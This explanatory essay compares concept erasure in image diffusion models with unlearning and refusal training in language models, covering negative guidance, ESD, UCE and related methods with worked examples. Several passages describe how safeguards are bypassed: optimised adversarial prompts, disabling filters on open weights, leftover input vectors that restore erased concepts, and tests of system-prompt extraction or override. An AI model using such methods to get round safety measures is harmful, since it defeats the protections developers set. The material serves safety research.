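# What image generation safety research has learned that language model alignment has not

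## How do the two kinds of model work, and what does it mean to remove a concept?

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion produce a picture from a written description, while language models such as those behind ChatGPT produce text. Developers train both on very large collections of material, much of it from the web. After training, both can produce things that some people don't want them to, such as a painter's style, a private person's likeness or detailed knowledge of dangerous biology. Concept erasure is the attempt to change a trained model so that it no longer produces a particular person, style, object or body of knowledge. Most papers on language models call this unlearning.

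Researchers who work on image models have spent years erasing concepts and then trying to recover them, and they may know some things that people who align language models have yet to learn. But ideas have also moved from language models to image models. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method for Stable Diffusion, notes that others had already used a similar subtraction to reduce undesirable output from language models, and cites earlier work that edited single facts in text generators. So for each finding about images, we need to ask whether it holds for text, and on what evidence. Someone may have run the same experiment on a language model, the two methods may share a mechanism, or they may only resemble each other. The answer depends largely on how each kind of model generates its output.

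### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. To train one, developers take a picture, add a known amount of noise and have a network guess what they added. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this much cheaper by first compressing the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and doing all the adding and removing of noise there. The training loss is

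$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the latent at noise level $t$, $c$ is the encoded prompt, $\epsilon$ is the true noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess. The loss rewards good guesses about noise and nothing else.

Stable Diffusion has three parts: a text encoder, a denoising network called a U-Net, and a decoder. The encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The U-Net takes these vectors and a latent, which starts as pure noise, and predicts the noise in the latent. A sampling rule removes some of that noise. This cycle repeats, say 50 times, and then the decoder turns the clean latent into a picture.

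The words act on the picture through layers of the U-Net called cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text. The vector length $d$ only keeps the numbers in a sensible range. Each location in the half-finished picture compares its query with the key of every token, and the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. The location then receives a mixture of the tokens' values, using these weights. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this as a linear combination of the text embeddings, weighted by their correlation with the image features.

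Gandikota and colleagues call the cross-attention layers a gateway to the prompt. They illustrate this with two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only in that picture, while self-attention, in which locations in the picture attend to one another, contributed to it in both. A diffusion model's knowledge of a concept therefore has at least two parts, a link from the word and an ability to draw the concept without the word, and an edit to one may leave the other unchanged.

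In practice nearly everyone also strengthens the prompt, by a method that Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

The first term is the prediction without the prompt. The bracket is the difference the prompt makes, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ multiplies it. With $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $\alpha = 1$ the result is the ordinary prediction given the prompt. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 deliberately exaggerates the prompt's effect. If some entry of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as $(1+w)$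 times the prediction with the prompt minus $w$ times the prediction without it, so $\alpha = 1 + w$. They get both predictions from one network by blanking out the conditioning at random during training.

This pushes the picture towards images that an imaginary classifier would confidently match to the prompt, but it also reduces variety. Ho and Salimans warn that the difference between two learned predictions is not in general the gradient of any actual classifier. The formula remains the usual starting point, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) still builds on it. Erasure researchers are interested in the term in brackets because it isolates what one phrase contributes, which allows them to subtract that contribution.

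### From one token to the next

Nearly all current language models are autoregressive. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes how they generate text in a loop. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. After "The study found that", it might give 8% to "participants" and 6% to "women". A sampling rule picks one token, and the model runs again with that token added to the sequence. Pretraining applies the same prediction step to trillions of tokens and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable.

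In the usual language model design, the prompt is the start of the sequence that the model continues. Every later token attends to the prompt through the same mechanism it uses for the model's own output, so the prompt has no separate pathway into the model.

A model fresh from pretraining only completes text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected dataset. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, the usual alternative, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, which contain far fewer weights. A layer of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights, while two added matrices of 4,000 by 8 have 64,000 in total. LoRA also works on diffusion models, where the saving helps people restore an erased concept as much as it helps them erase one.

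Models learn to refuse through the same kind of training. Developers add harmful requests paired with polite refusals to the fine-tuning data, and the model learns to give the refusals a high probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues in which fine-tuning data with about 5% such pairs was often enough for a model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model produces answers, a scoring model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

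None of this training is designed to remove knowledge from the model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives a pair of prompts that request the same technical information, one worded neutrally and the other in a way that sounds malicious. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, answered the first in full and declined the second. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score for the answer itself, so a plainly unsafe answer earns zero however innocent the question looked. In a controlled comparison, this improved safety on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, a category that includes much of biology. The new reward still trains what the model says rather than removing what it knows. Refusal can also work through different mechanisms. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen,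 Dras and Naseem, 2026) trained three open-weight models to refuse by three different methods and found that the method changed how the model computes refusal internally.

Because prompts enter the two kinds of model differently, a diffusion model may not follow an instruction to forget a concept. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, put an instruction to forget Vincent van Gogh before a request for a picture of him, and the picture still showed him. Across ten concepts, the instruction lowered the similarity between the encoded prompt and the concept by an average of only 0.045, a result close to that of a control prompt that just repeated the concept. Deleting the concept's tokens lowered the similarity by 0.241. Inside the U-Net, the instruction words drew attention, but the concept's tokens kept almost all of theirs.

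This is good evidence about generators with this type of text encoder, though the sample was small, with eight images per concept and prompt type. It is weaker evidence of a contrast with language models, because Zhang and colleagues did not test any and the earlier success they cite is in-context unlearning. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language model unlearning, describes that method as placing examples in the prompt, not giving a command to forget.

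### What "remove" can mean

A developer who wants to remove Van Gogh's style from an image generator, or a body of biology knowledge from a language model, could mean several things by "remove."

Hiding is the least demanding and means that ordinary prompts stop producing the concept. A filter that discards pictures resembling Van Gogh's, or blocks answers about virology, does this without changing the model. Avoidance means that the model itself generates something else, although it could still produce the concept if its generation were redirected. A language model that declines biology questions it could answer is an example. Removal means that the model has lost the ability to produce the concept, and no prompt or manipulation can bring it out unless the model is taught it again.

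Avoidance can be narrow or broad. Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion in two ways. When they changed only the cross-attention weights, Van Gogh's style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles were almost unchanged. When they changed the U-Net's other weights instead, aspects of his style also faded from images in other painters' styles. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) class both edits as avoidance, although the broader one looks more like removal.

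A model's output does not show whether an edit removed the knowledge or only bypassed it. When asked for a dog, an edited image model may return a clean picture of something else, which many papers count as success. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model also returns a coherent picture for a string of random letters, so a coherent substitute would be expected in either case. Text models present the same problem. WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that serves as a harmless proxy for dangerous biology knowledge, has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. An edited model that scores 25% may have lost the knowledge, or it may have kept it and learned to answer at random.

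Ren and colleagues formally define unlearning as getting close to the output distribution of a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. This definition is clear enough for a particular set of documents, but it suits a concept badly because nobody can list all the data from which a model learned it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, use the example of Spiderman. If developers delete every copyrighted image of the character, the model may still assemble him from what remains, such as photographs of people in costume. If they delete everything to do with comic books, spiders, and red and blue, they also remove a great deal of unrelated material.

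Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* that early studies required only that the concept be absent from the output when the prompt named it. A model could meet that standard if the concept were hidden rather than removed. They prefer to define unlearning as minimising the probability, over all inputs, that an ideal detector would find the concept in the output. No such detector exists. A style classifier is a tolerable substitute for Van Gogh, but biology knowledge can be spread over many sentences, none of which would trigger a detector on its own.

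### Where to intervene, and who can undo it

A developer can act at several points between the training data and the user's screen. The last column of the table covers the case where an adversary has the model's weights.

| Level | Van Gogh's style | Biology knowledge | How to try to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out his paintings | Leave out the relevant papers | Train on the missing material |
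| Weights | Fine-tune the U-Net away from the style | Fine-tune towards refusal, or against the unwanted text | Search for unusual inputs, or train further |
| Activations | Subtract a direction for the style as the U-Net runs | Subtract a direction for the topic as the model runs | Run the model without the subtraction |
| Sampling | Guide each denoising step away from the style | Shift the next-token probabilities | Use the ordinary sampling rule |
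| Filters | Discard pictures that a classifier flags | Block questions or answers that a classifier flags | Switch the filter off |

Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter against Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains information about him even if the generator does not.

Most adversaries do not have the model's weights. A customer of a hosted service can only send prompts. Someone with access to activations can read and alter the numbers inside the model while it runs, and someone with the weights can also train it further. These last two kinds of access tend to come together, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets both. Distinguishing levels of access is still useful because a removed concept may return as soon as somebody rewords a prompt, or only after hours of training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies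 unlearning in a similar way. Suppression of behaviour holds against people who send ordinary prompts, a weakened internal representation is the next level, and true forgetting would hold even against those with full access to the model. The survey considers true forgetting an open problem for large language models.

Developers protect hosted models with several layers of defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine safety training with input and output filters and further monitors, but adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Most of these defences are lost once the weights are public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls external filters trivial to disable, a problem image researchers met early, when the first Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter that any user could turn off. The Consensus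 regards curating the training data as the state of the art for open weights, though *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that the protection lasts when developers filter out whole fields of science, but not when they filter for toxicity or niche topics.

Gandikota and colleagues proposed their edit as a solution to the filter problem. They wrote that it removes concepts "permanently" and that users cannot bypass it even if they have the weights. An edited U-Net has no filter to turn off, but an erasure is permanent only if it also withstands two other things a user with the weights can do, which are to search for inputs that no ordinary person would type and to resume training.

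## Can a model be pushed away from a concept while it generates?

An instruction to forget Van Gogh, the simplest way to try to keep him out of a picture, barely changes the encoded prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that it barely changes the pictures either. They scored pictures made with and without the instruction using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The instruction lowered the score by an average of 0.0006. The score fell for six of their ten concepts, about what would be expected by chance.

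Inside the U-Net, the share of cross-attention on the concept's tokens, averaged over the picture and the denoising steps, fell by only about 0.4 percentage points. A likely reason for the failure is that cross-attention mixes the tokens' values with non-negative weights, so one token cannot directly cancel another. A different kind of text encoder might use the instruction to alter its encoding of "Van Gogh" before the U-Net receives it, and Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to CLIP-style encoders, which Stable Diffusion uses.

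Their prompt also contradicted itself by asking for Van Gogh straight after asking the model to forget him, but the failure occurs without such a contradiction. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of requesting a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache", which almost guarantees one. That is why Stable Diffusion and similar systems have a second text box for a negative prompt. The user types "a mustache" there, and the sampler subtracts it.

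### Reversing the sign

Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of the difference that a prompt makes. Negative guidance subtracts one:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \lambda\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c^-, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the wanted prompt, $c^-$ is the negative prompt and $\lambda$ is the strength. If the bracketed term is 0.1, a strength of 5 subtracts 0.5 from the prediction for the wanted prompt. A common variant replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with the negative prompt, so the sampler extrapolates from the unwanted prediction towards the wanted one.

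Koulischer and colleagues show that reversing the sign of guidance changes the distribution that the sampler targets. Ordinary guidance weights pictures by $p(x)\,p(c|x)^\lambda$, where $p(c|x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ shows concept $c$, and $\lambda$ is the guidance strength. Reversing the sign changes the weight to $p(x)/p(c^-|x)^\lambda$, where $c^-$ is the concept to avoid. At strength 1, a picture with a one-in-a-million chance of containing a moustache then gets a thousand times the boost of a picture with a one-in-a-thousand chance, although neither has a moustache.

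A toy example shows the damage. Suppose every picture is a point in a plane, whose first coordinate measures how much egg the picture contains and whose second measures its brightness. 90% of pictures come from an eggless cluster centred on (0, 0). The other 10% come from a cluster centred on (4, 2), because pictures of eggs happen to be brighter. Both clusters are round, with a standard deviation of 1. Up to scale and sign, a diffusion model's noise prediction is a pull towards more probable pictures. For either cluster on its own, this pull is the arrow from the current point to the cluster's centre.

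At (0, 0), the ordinary pull on a picture is close to zero and the pull towards eggs is (4, 2), so negative guidance at strength 1 pushes the picture by (-4, -2). The picture drifts until the pull back towards its own cluster balances the push, at about (-4, -2). It never contained an egg, but it is now two standard deviations too dark and four off along the other axis. At (4, 2), in the middle of the eggs, nearly every picture nearby has eggs in it, so the ordinary prediction and the egg prediction are almost the same, and the push away is only about (-0.0016, -0.0008).

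So a fixed strength pushes hardest where there is nothing to remove. Negative prompts still work in practice, partly because the sampler starts pushing early, while noise still blurs the two clusters together. In *Signed Rectified Flow*, Liao, Su and colleagues (2026) used two-dimensional mixtures of clusters to compare constant guidance with guidance whose strength depended on the ratio of unwanted to wanted density. Weak constant guidance left samples near the unwanted clusters, and strong constant guidance drove them into regions with almost no wanted data. The density-dependent guidance avoided both problems. Koulischer and colleagues, who found a similar failure in one dimension, caution that it may be less severe in the very high-dimensional space of real pictures.

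### Setting the strength from the picture

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early partial remedy. At each step, its sampler makes a third prediction from a list of words describing inappropriate content. It compares this with the prediction for the user's prompt, entry by entry, and subtracts only where the gap falls below a threshold. It makes no corrections in the first steps, so that the overall composition can form, and builds up momentum in directions that need repeated correction.

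Schramowski and colleagues tested Safe Latent Diffusion on 4,703 prompts from real users, with ten pictures per prompt. Plain Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures 39% of the time, and an ordinary negative prompt cut this to 18%. Safe Latent Diffusion reached 13% at its strong setting and 9% at its maximum, though its weak setting (29%) did worse than the negative prompt. The classifier's false positive rate is also about 9%, so the true figure for the maximum setting may be lower. The idea came partly from language model research. Schramowski and colleagues cite earlier work by Schick and colleagues, who had shown that language models could reduce the toxicity of their own text by using what they had already learned about toxicity.

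The timing of the push also matters. According to *VSF* (2025), a paper on guidance for fast generators, Ban and colleagues found in 2024 that a negative prompt takes effect late, by neutralising content, such as a moustache, that the model has already begun to draw. They also found that applying it too early could induce the unwanted concept.

Dynamic Negative Guidance, the method of Koulischer and colleagues, deals with place and time together by changing the target. Instead of dividing by the probability of the unwanted concept, it multiplies by the probability that the concept is absent, $p(x)\,(1 - p(c^-|x))$. Differentiating the logarithm of the second factor gives the same subtraction as before, but with a strength that varies:

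$$\lambda(x,t) = \lambda_0 \,\frac{p_t(c^-|x)}{1 - p_t(c^-|x)}$$

The fraction is the odds that the unwanted concept is present. In the toy example, the odds at (0, 0) are about 0.000005, so the push disappears. At (4, 2) the odds are about 2,400, which turns the push of (-0.0016, -0.0008) into almost exactly (-4, -2), enough to move the picture to the centre of the eggless cluster.

The sampler still has to estimate how likely a half-finished picture is to contain the unwanted concept. Koulischer and colleagues start from a low probability and update it after every step. The probability rises if the new picture is closer to what the model predicted with the unwanted prompt than to what it predicted without it, and falls otherwise. They tested this on Stable Diffusion with prompts that imply an object without naming it, such as "English breakfast", which usually produces an egg. With "egg"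 as the negative prompt, both the fixed and the dynamic method removed it. With an unrelated negative prompt about a skyline, the fixed method still changed parts of the picture, including a tea cup, while the dynamic method switched off. They used only five prompts in this part of the study and did not confirm with an object detector that the eggs were gone. The stronger evidence comes from small image generators trained on labelled pictures, where the dynamic method was better than both a fixed negative prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion at removing a class while keeping the others in balance.

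Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, doubt that the odds can be estimated well for free text. "Everything except Van Gogh" is not a class that any model has learned, and the odds are very sensitive near certainty, going from 9 to 99 as the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.99. Their alternative compares distances between noise predictions:

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c^-) \rVert^2$$

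The presence score is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the unwanted prediction than to the empty one. Suppose the empty prediction is (0, 0), the unwanted one is (1, 0) and the one for the user's prompt is (0.8, 0.3). The squared distance from the user's prediction is 0.73 to the empty prediction and 0.13 to the unwanted one, so the score is 0.60. If the user's prediction were (-0.2, 0.9), the score would be -1.40.

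The full method weights these scores, adds them up over the steps so far, and includes a forecast based on the model's current guess at the finished picture. If the total exceeds a threshold, the sampler makes the smallest change that brings it down to the threshold; otherwise, it changes nothing. In the example, with a threshold of zero and no earlier steps, this would move the prediction from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.3), which is equally far from the other two. The second coordinate, which is unrelated to the unwanted concept, doesn't change. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply the correction by a factor above 1, which they found made removal more robust.

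Thirty people judged which of five artists' styles each picture showed, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, where the unwanted concept was nudity and the prompts were everyday captions. FID is a statistical distance between two sets of pictures, here the guided ones and the original model's, and lower means closer.

| Method | Van Gogh recognised | Other artists recognised | Change to ordinary pictures (FID) |
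|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 83.7% | 80.3% | – |
| Fixed negative prompt | 37.6% | 81.6% | 51.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 30.4% | 72.4% | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 25.9% | 82.0% | 36.1 |

Concept Removal Guidance does best in every column, but the results for the other methods fit the theory less well. Human judges saw no harm to other artists' styles from the fixed negative prompt, but GPT-4o, judging the same task, recognized those styles 74% of the time, compared with 90% without guidance. Dynamic Negative Guidance, which is designed to leave unrelated pictures alone, changed ordinary pictures slightly more than the fixed prompt did. Choi and colleagues ran it for comparison with their own method, so its settings may not have been the best available. Still, the result suggests that adapting the guidance strength works only as well as the estimate used to set it.

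P4D is a set of prompts that other researchers optimised to get around safeguards. On these prompts, the unprotected model produced the unwanted content 85.4% of the time. A fixed negative prompt reduced this to 33.8%, and Concept Removal Guidance reduced it to 2.6%. The prompts were not designed to get around Concept Removal Guidance, and Choi and colleagues accept that an attacker who adapts to it may still get through.

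Other methods get the estimate from different sources. Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, pass the model's prediction of the finished picture to an outside CLIP or vision-language model, and steer only when it gives the concept a probability above 0.5. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* also identifies which regions of the picture are affected, and steers them towards a safe alternative as well as away from the unwanted concept. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) criticises the usual practice of using a single unsafe prompt to define what to avoid, detect whether it is present, supply the correction and determine how long the correction lasts. Separating these functions cut the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts against Safe Latent Diffusion from 48.1%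 to 8.9%, though ordinary pictures matched their captions slightly less well.

In *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Takagi and Sugiyama (2026) argue that none of these methods gives the strength setting a clear meaning. They object that with a fixed negative prompt or Dynamic Negative Guidance, the distribution being sampled is unknown, and extra computing does not reduce the error. Their own sampler generates many pictures side by side, trains a small classifier on them as it goes, and reweights or resamples them so that the group approaches a stated target, $p(x)\,(1 - p(c^-|x))^\lambda$. The match becomes exact as the number of pictures grows, but this takes a lot of computation for somebody who wants a single picture.

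All these methods steer the model away from a concept only during generation, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the subtraction. Gandikota and colleagues avoided this weakness by training the model to match the negatively guided prediction, which builds the steering into its weights.

### The same subtraction on text

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, brought the formula to language models. They applied it to the probabilities of the next token, which spared them from intervening in the model's internal activations:

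$$\log \hat p(w) = \log q(w) + \gamma\left[\log p(w) - \log q(w)\right]$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ after the wanted prompt, and $q(w)$ is its probability after no prompt or a negative one. Each token's score is $p^\gamma/q^{\gamma-1}$, rescaled so the scores sum to one. At $\gamma = 1$ the model behaves normally. A diffusion model needs special training to make predictions without a prompt, but a language model can already continue a text whose beginning is missing, so the method works on existing language models with about twice the computation.

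Guidance helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On LAMBADA, a test of completing passages, it raised the score of a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% scored by PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it lowered the same LLaMA model's score from 56.0% to 52.7%. In a blind comparison using a negative prompt, people preferred the guided answers from the assistant GPT4All 75% of the time.

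Dividing by $q$ can also make the sampler favour nonsensical tokens when $q$ is tiny, as in the moustache problem. At strength 2 the score is $p^2/q$. A sensible token with a probability of 0.5 under both prompts scores 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A nonsensical token with $p$ = 0.001 and $q$ = 0.000001 scores 0.000001/0.000001 = 1. The sampler is now twice as likely to choose the nonsensical token as the sensible one, only because the nonsensical token was even less probable under the other prompt.

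Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, dealt with it by adding a plausibility threshold taken from earlier work on contrastive decoding. The sampler discards any token whose ordinary probability is less than a tenth of the most probable token's. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.5, the cut-off is 0.05, and the sampler drops the nonsensical token before computing its score. This is easy with text because the sampler has a finite list of options at every step and can remove the bad ones. A diffusion model produces continuous numbers, so its designers have to make do with measures such as capping the strength.

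Mu and colleagues wanted models to obey the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Their negative prompt was typically the same conversation without the system prompt, so the subtraction amplified the developer's instructions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both as released and after further training on examples of obeying and disobeying system prompts. The table gives the percentage of cases passed without guidance and with guidance at a strength of 1.5.

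| Test | As released | As released, guided | Trained further | Trained further, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten cases, about half with a list of banned words | 51.9 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Distraction by unrelated tasks | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| Attempts to extract or override a secret code | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Precise formatting and wording rules | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

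Guidance clearly helped the released model resist distraction and follow precise rules, but its gain on the handwritten cases was well within the margin of error. Guidance added almost nothing after the extra training, and training alone beat guidance alone on all four tests.

### Neglected, or not needed?

These results suggest that language models need negative guidance less than image generators do. Developers added negative prompts to image generators because the text encoders could not handle "without". A user can tell an assistant trained to follow instructions to leave Van Gogh out of an essay, and if it does so unreliably, further training seems a better remedy than negative guidance.

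Mu and colleagues strengthened instructions, some of which were prohibitions. But they did not test subtracting an unwanted topic directly, which is what image researchers care about. When they added up to 20 conditional rules to a text adventure game, the pass rates of GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and other models of the time fell towards zero, even though no user was trying to break the rules. The real system prompts they collected contained about five rules on average, but someone who wants a model to avoid a long list of things may not be able to rely on instructions.

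Neither Mu and colleagues nor Sanchez and colleagues varied the strength between tokens according to whether an unwanted topic had come up. Two papers are too few to show that the whole field neglected the problem, and Schick and colleagues were steering text models away from unwanted output before Safe Latent Diffusion existed. Difficulty doesn't explain this omission well, because estimating whether the topic has come up should be easier for text. Koulischer and colleagues have to approximate how probable each denoising step was under the unwanted prompt, whereas a language model computes the probability of every token directly.

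Suppose the chance of an unwanted topic starts at 1%, and each of the next ten tokens is 1.5 times as probable under a prompt for that topic as under the ordinary prompt. Multiplying the ratios raises the chance to about 58%, and the odds, which set the strength of the push, rise from 0.01 to about 1.4. If the text then changes topic, the ratios fall below one and the push weakens. This calculation assumes that a prompt describing a topic gives realistic probabilities for text about it. Choi and colleagues found the same assumption inadequate for images.

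## Can a concept be trained out of the weights?

Gandikota and colleagues built negative guidance into a model's weights with a method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). They copy the U-Net, freeze the copy, and train the original until its plain prediction for "Van Gogh" matches what the frozen copy would predict under negative guidance. The sampler then no longer needs to apply negative guidance itself.

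### A frozen copy as the teacher

ESD aims at the same distribution as negative guidance of a fixed strength. In terms of noise predictions, the target is

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the frozen weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones, $c$ for the concept and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. In each training step, the edited model partly denoises a picture for the prompt "Van Gogh". The frozen copy predicts the noise in that half-finished picture twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the formula combines the two predictions into a target. Training then adjusts the edited weights to shrink the squared gap between the edited model's own prediction and the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, one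 picture at a time. They need no paintings, because the original model supplies what it knows about Van Gogh.

Suppose one entry of the frozen copy's prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At strength 1, the target is 0.1. If the name had no effect, the prediction would be 0.2, so ESD trains the model to reverse the name's effect rather than just remove it. The sampler then amplifies the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. Assuming that training left the prediction for the empty prompt unchanged, a guidance scale of 7.5 turns the original model's 0.3 into 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 and the edited model's 0.1 into 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.1 = −0.55.

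Human judges saw a large effect. Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. Across five contemporary artists and series, the artists' own works averaged 3.85 and Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, slightly more than real works by a similar artist (3.16). A negative prompt lowered the imitations' average to 2.22, Safe Latent Diffusion to 2.00 and ESD to 1.12. The negative prompt probably did worse than ESD because it and the wanted prompt both named the artist, so the two predictions were nearly the same and the sampler had little to subtract.

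Whole objects were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues made ten edited models, each with one kind of object erased, and had an image classifier label 500 pictures per object. The classifier recognised the erased object 12.6% of the time on average, down from 78.2%, but it still recognised churches 54.2% of the time. The edits removed crosses from churches and ribs from parachutes but often left the rest of the object. Stronger edits erase more but also do more damage to other concepts. When the target was nudity, raising the strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of pictures removed from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

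### Solving for the new weights

ESD doesn't specify what should replace the erased concept. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) observes that ESD maps Van Gogh to a substitute that nobody can inspect, and that arbitrary substitutes often damage other concepts. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) lets the developer specify the substitute and needs no training.

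Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, start from the fact that each cross-attention layer turns a token's vector $c$ into a key and a value by multiplying it by two matrices. A developer can therefore write down the outputs that a matrix ought to give and solve for the matrix:

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

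$E$ is the list of concepts to erase, $c_i^*$ is the substitute for each (such as "art" for an artist's name), and $P$ is the list of concepts to preserve. This least-squares problem has an exact solution, which a computer finds in under a minute.

Take vectors with only two entries, and let the old matrix return every vector unchanged. Van Gogh's name is (1, 0), the substitute is (0.5, 0.5), and a concept to preserve is (0, 1). The solution is

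$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. But an artist at (0.6, 0.8) who was not on the preserve list moves to (0.3, 1.1), because part of that artist's vector points in Van Gogh's direction. The input (2, −1) now gives (1, 0), the old output for Van Gogh. There may be no ordinary word with that input vector, but the layers after the matrix would still draw a Van Gogh from its output.

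After UCE, the classifier recognised the erased object only 2.6% of the time across the ten objects, compared with 12.6% after ESD. Even though UCE had no preserve list, the classifier's accuracy on the other nine objects was 79.8%, compared with 63.2% for ESD and 78.2% for the original model. The test suits UCE because the prompts name the object, and UCE changes only the link from the name. In a later comparison, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), UCE failed to erase Mickey Mouse, while ESD noticeably altered Donald Duck.

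UCE can also erase many concepts at once. From a set of 1,000 artists, Gandikota and colleagues erased varying numbers, up to the full set, and preserved the rest. With 100 erased, pictures matched their captions almost as well as before, with a CLIP score of 30.1 against the original 31.3. With 500 erased, the score fell to 21.1, and FID, measured here against real photographs, rose from about 15 to 72. They suspect that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general ability to make pictures. The algebra may also contribute. The old matrix already satisfies every preservation constraint, so those constraints never conflict with one another. Each erasure requires an output that the old matrix does not produce, and with hundreds of erasures, there may be no single matrix that comes close to satisfying them all.

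The leftover input in the example has a counterpart in Stable Diffusion. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) start with a model edited with UCE. They calculate the vector that best reproduces the concept's old keys and values, erase that vector as well, and repeat. The procedure takes three seconds. Erasing unconstrained vectors ruined unrelated pictures, so they add a penalty that keeps the vectors short.

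### Training against an adversary

Searching for whatever still produces the concept and erasing that too is a form of adversarial training. Researchers developed adversarial training for image classifiers, which they trained on inputs altered to fool them.

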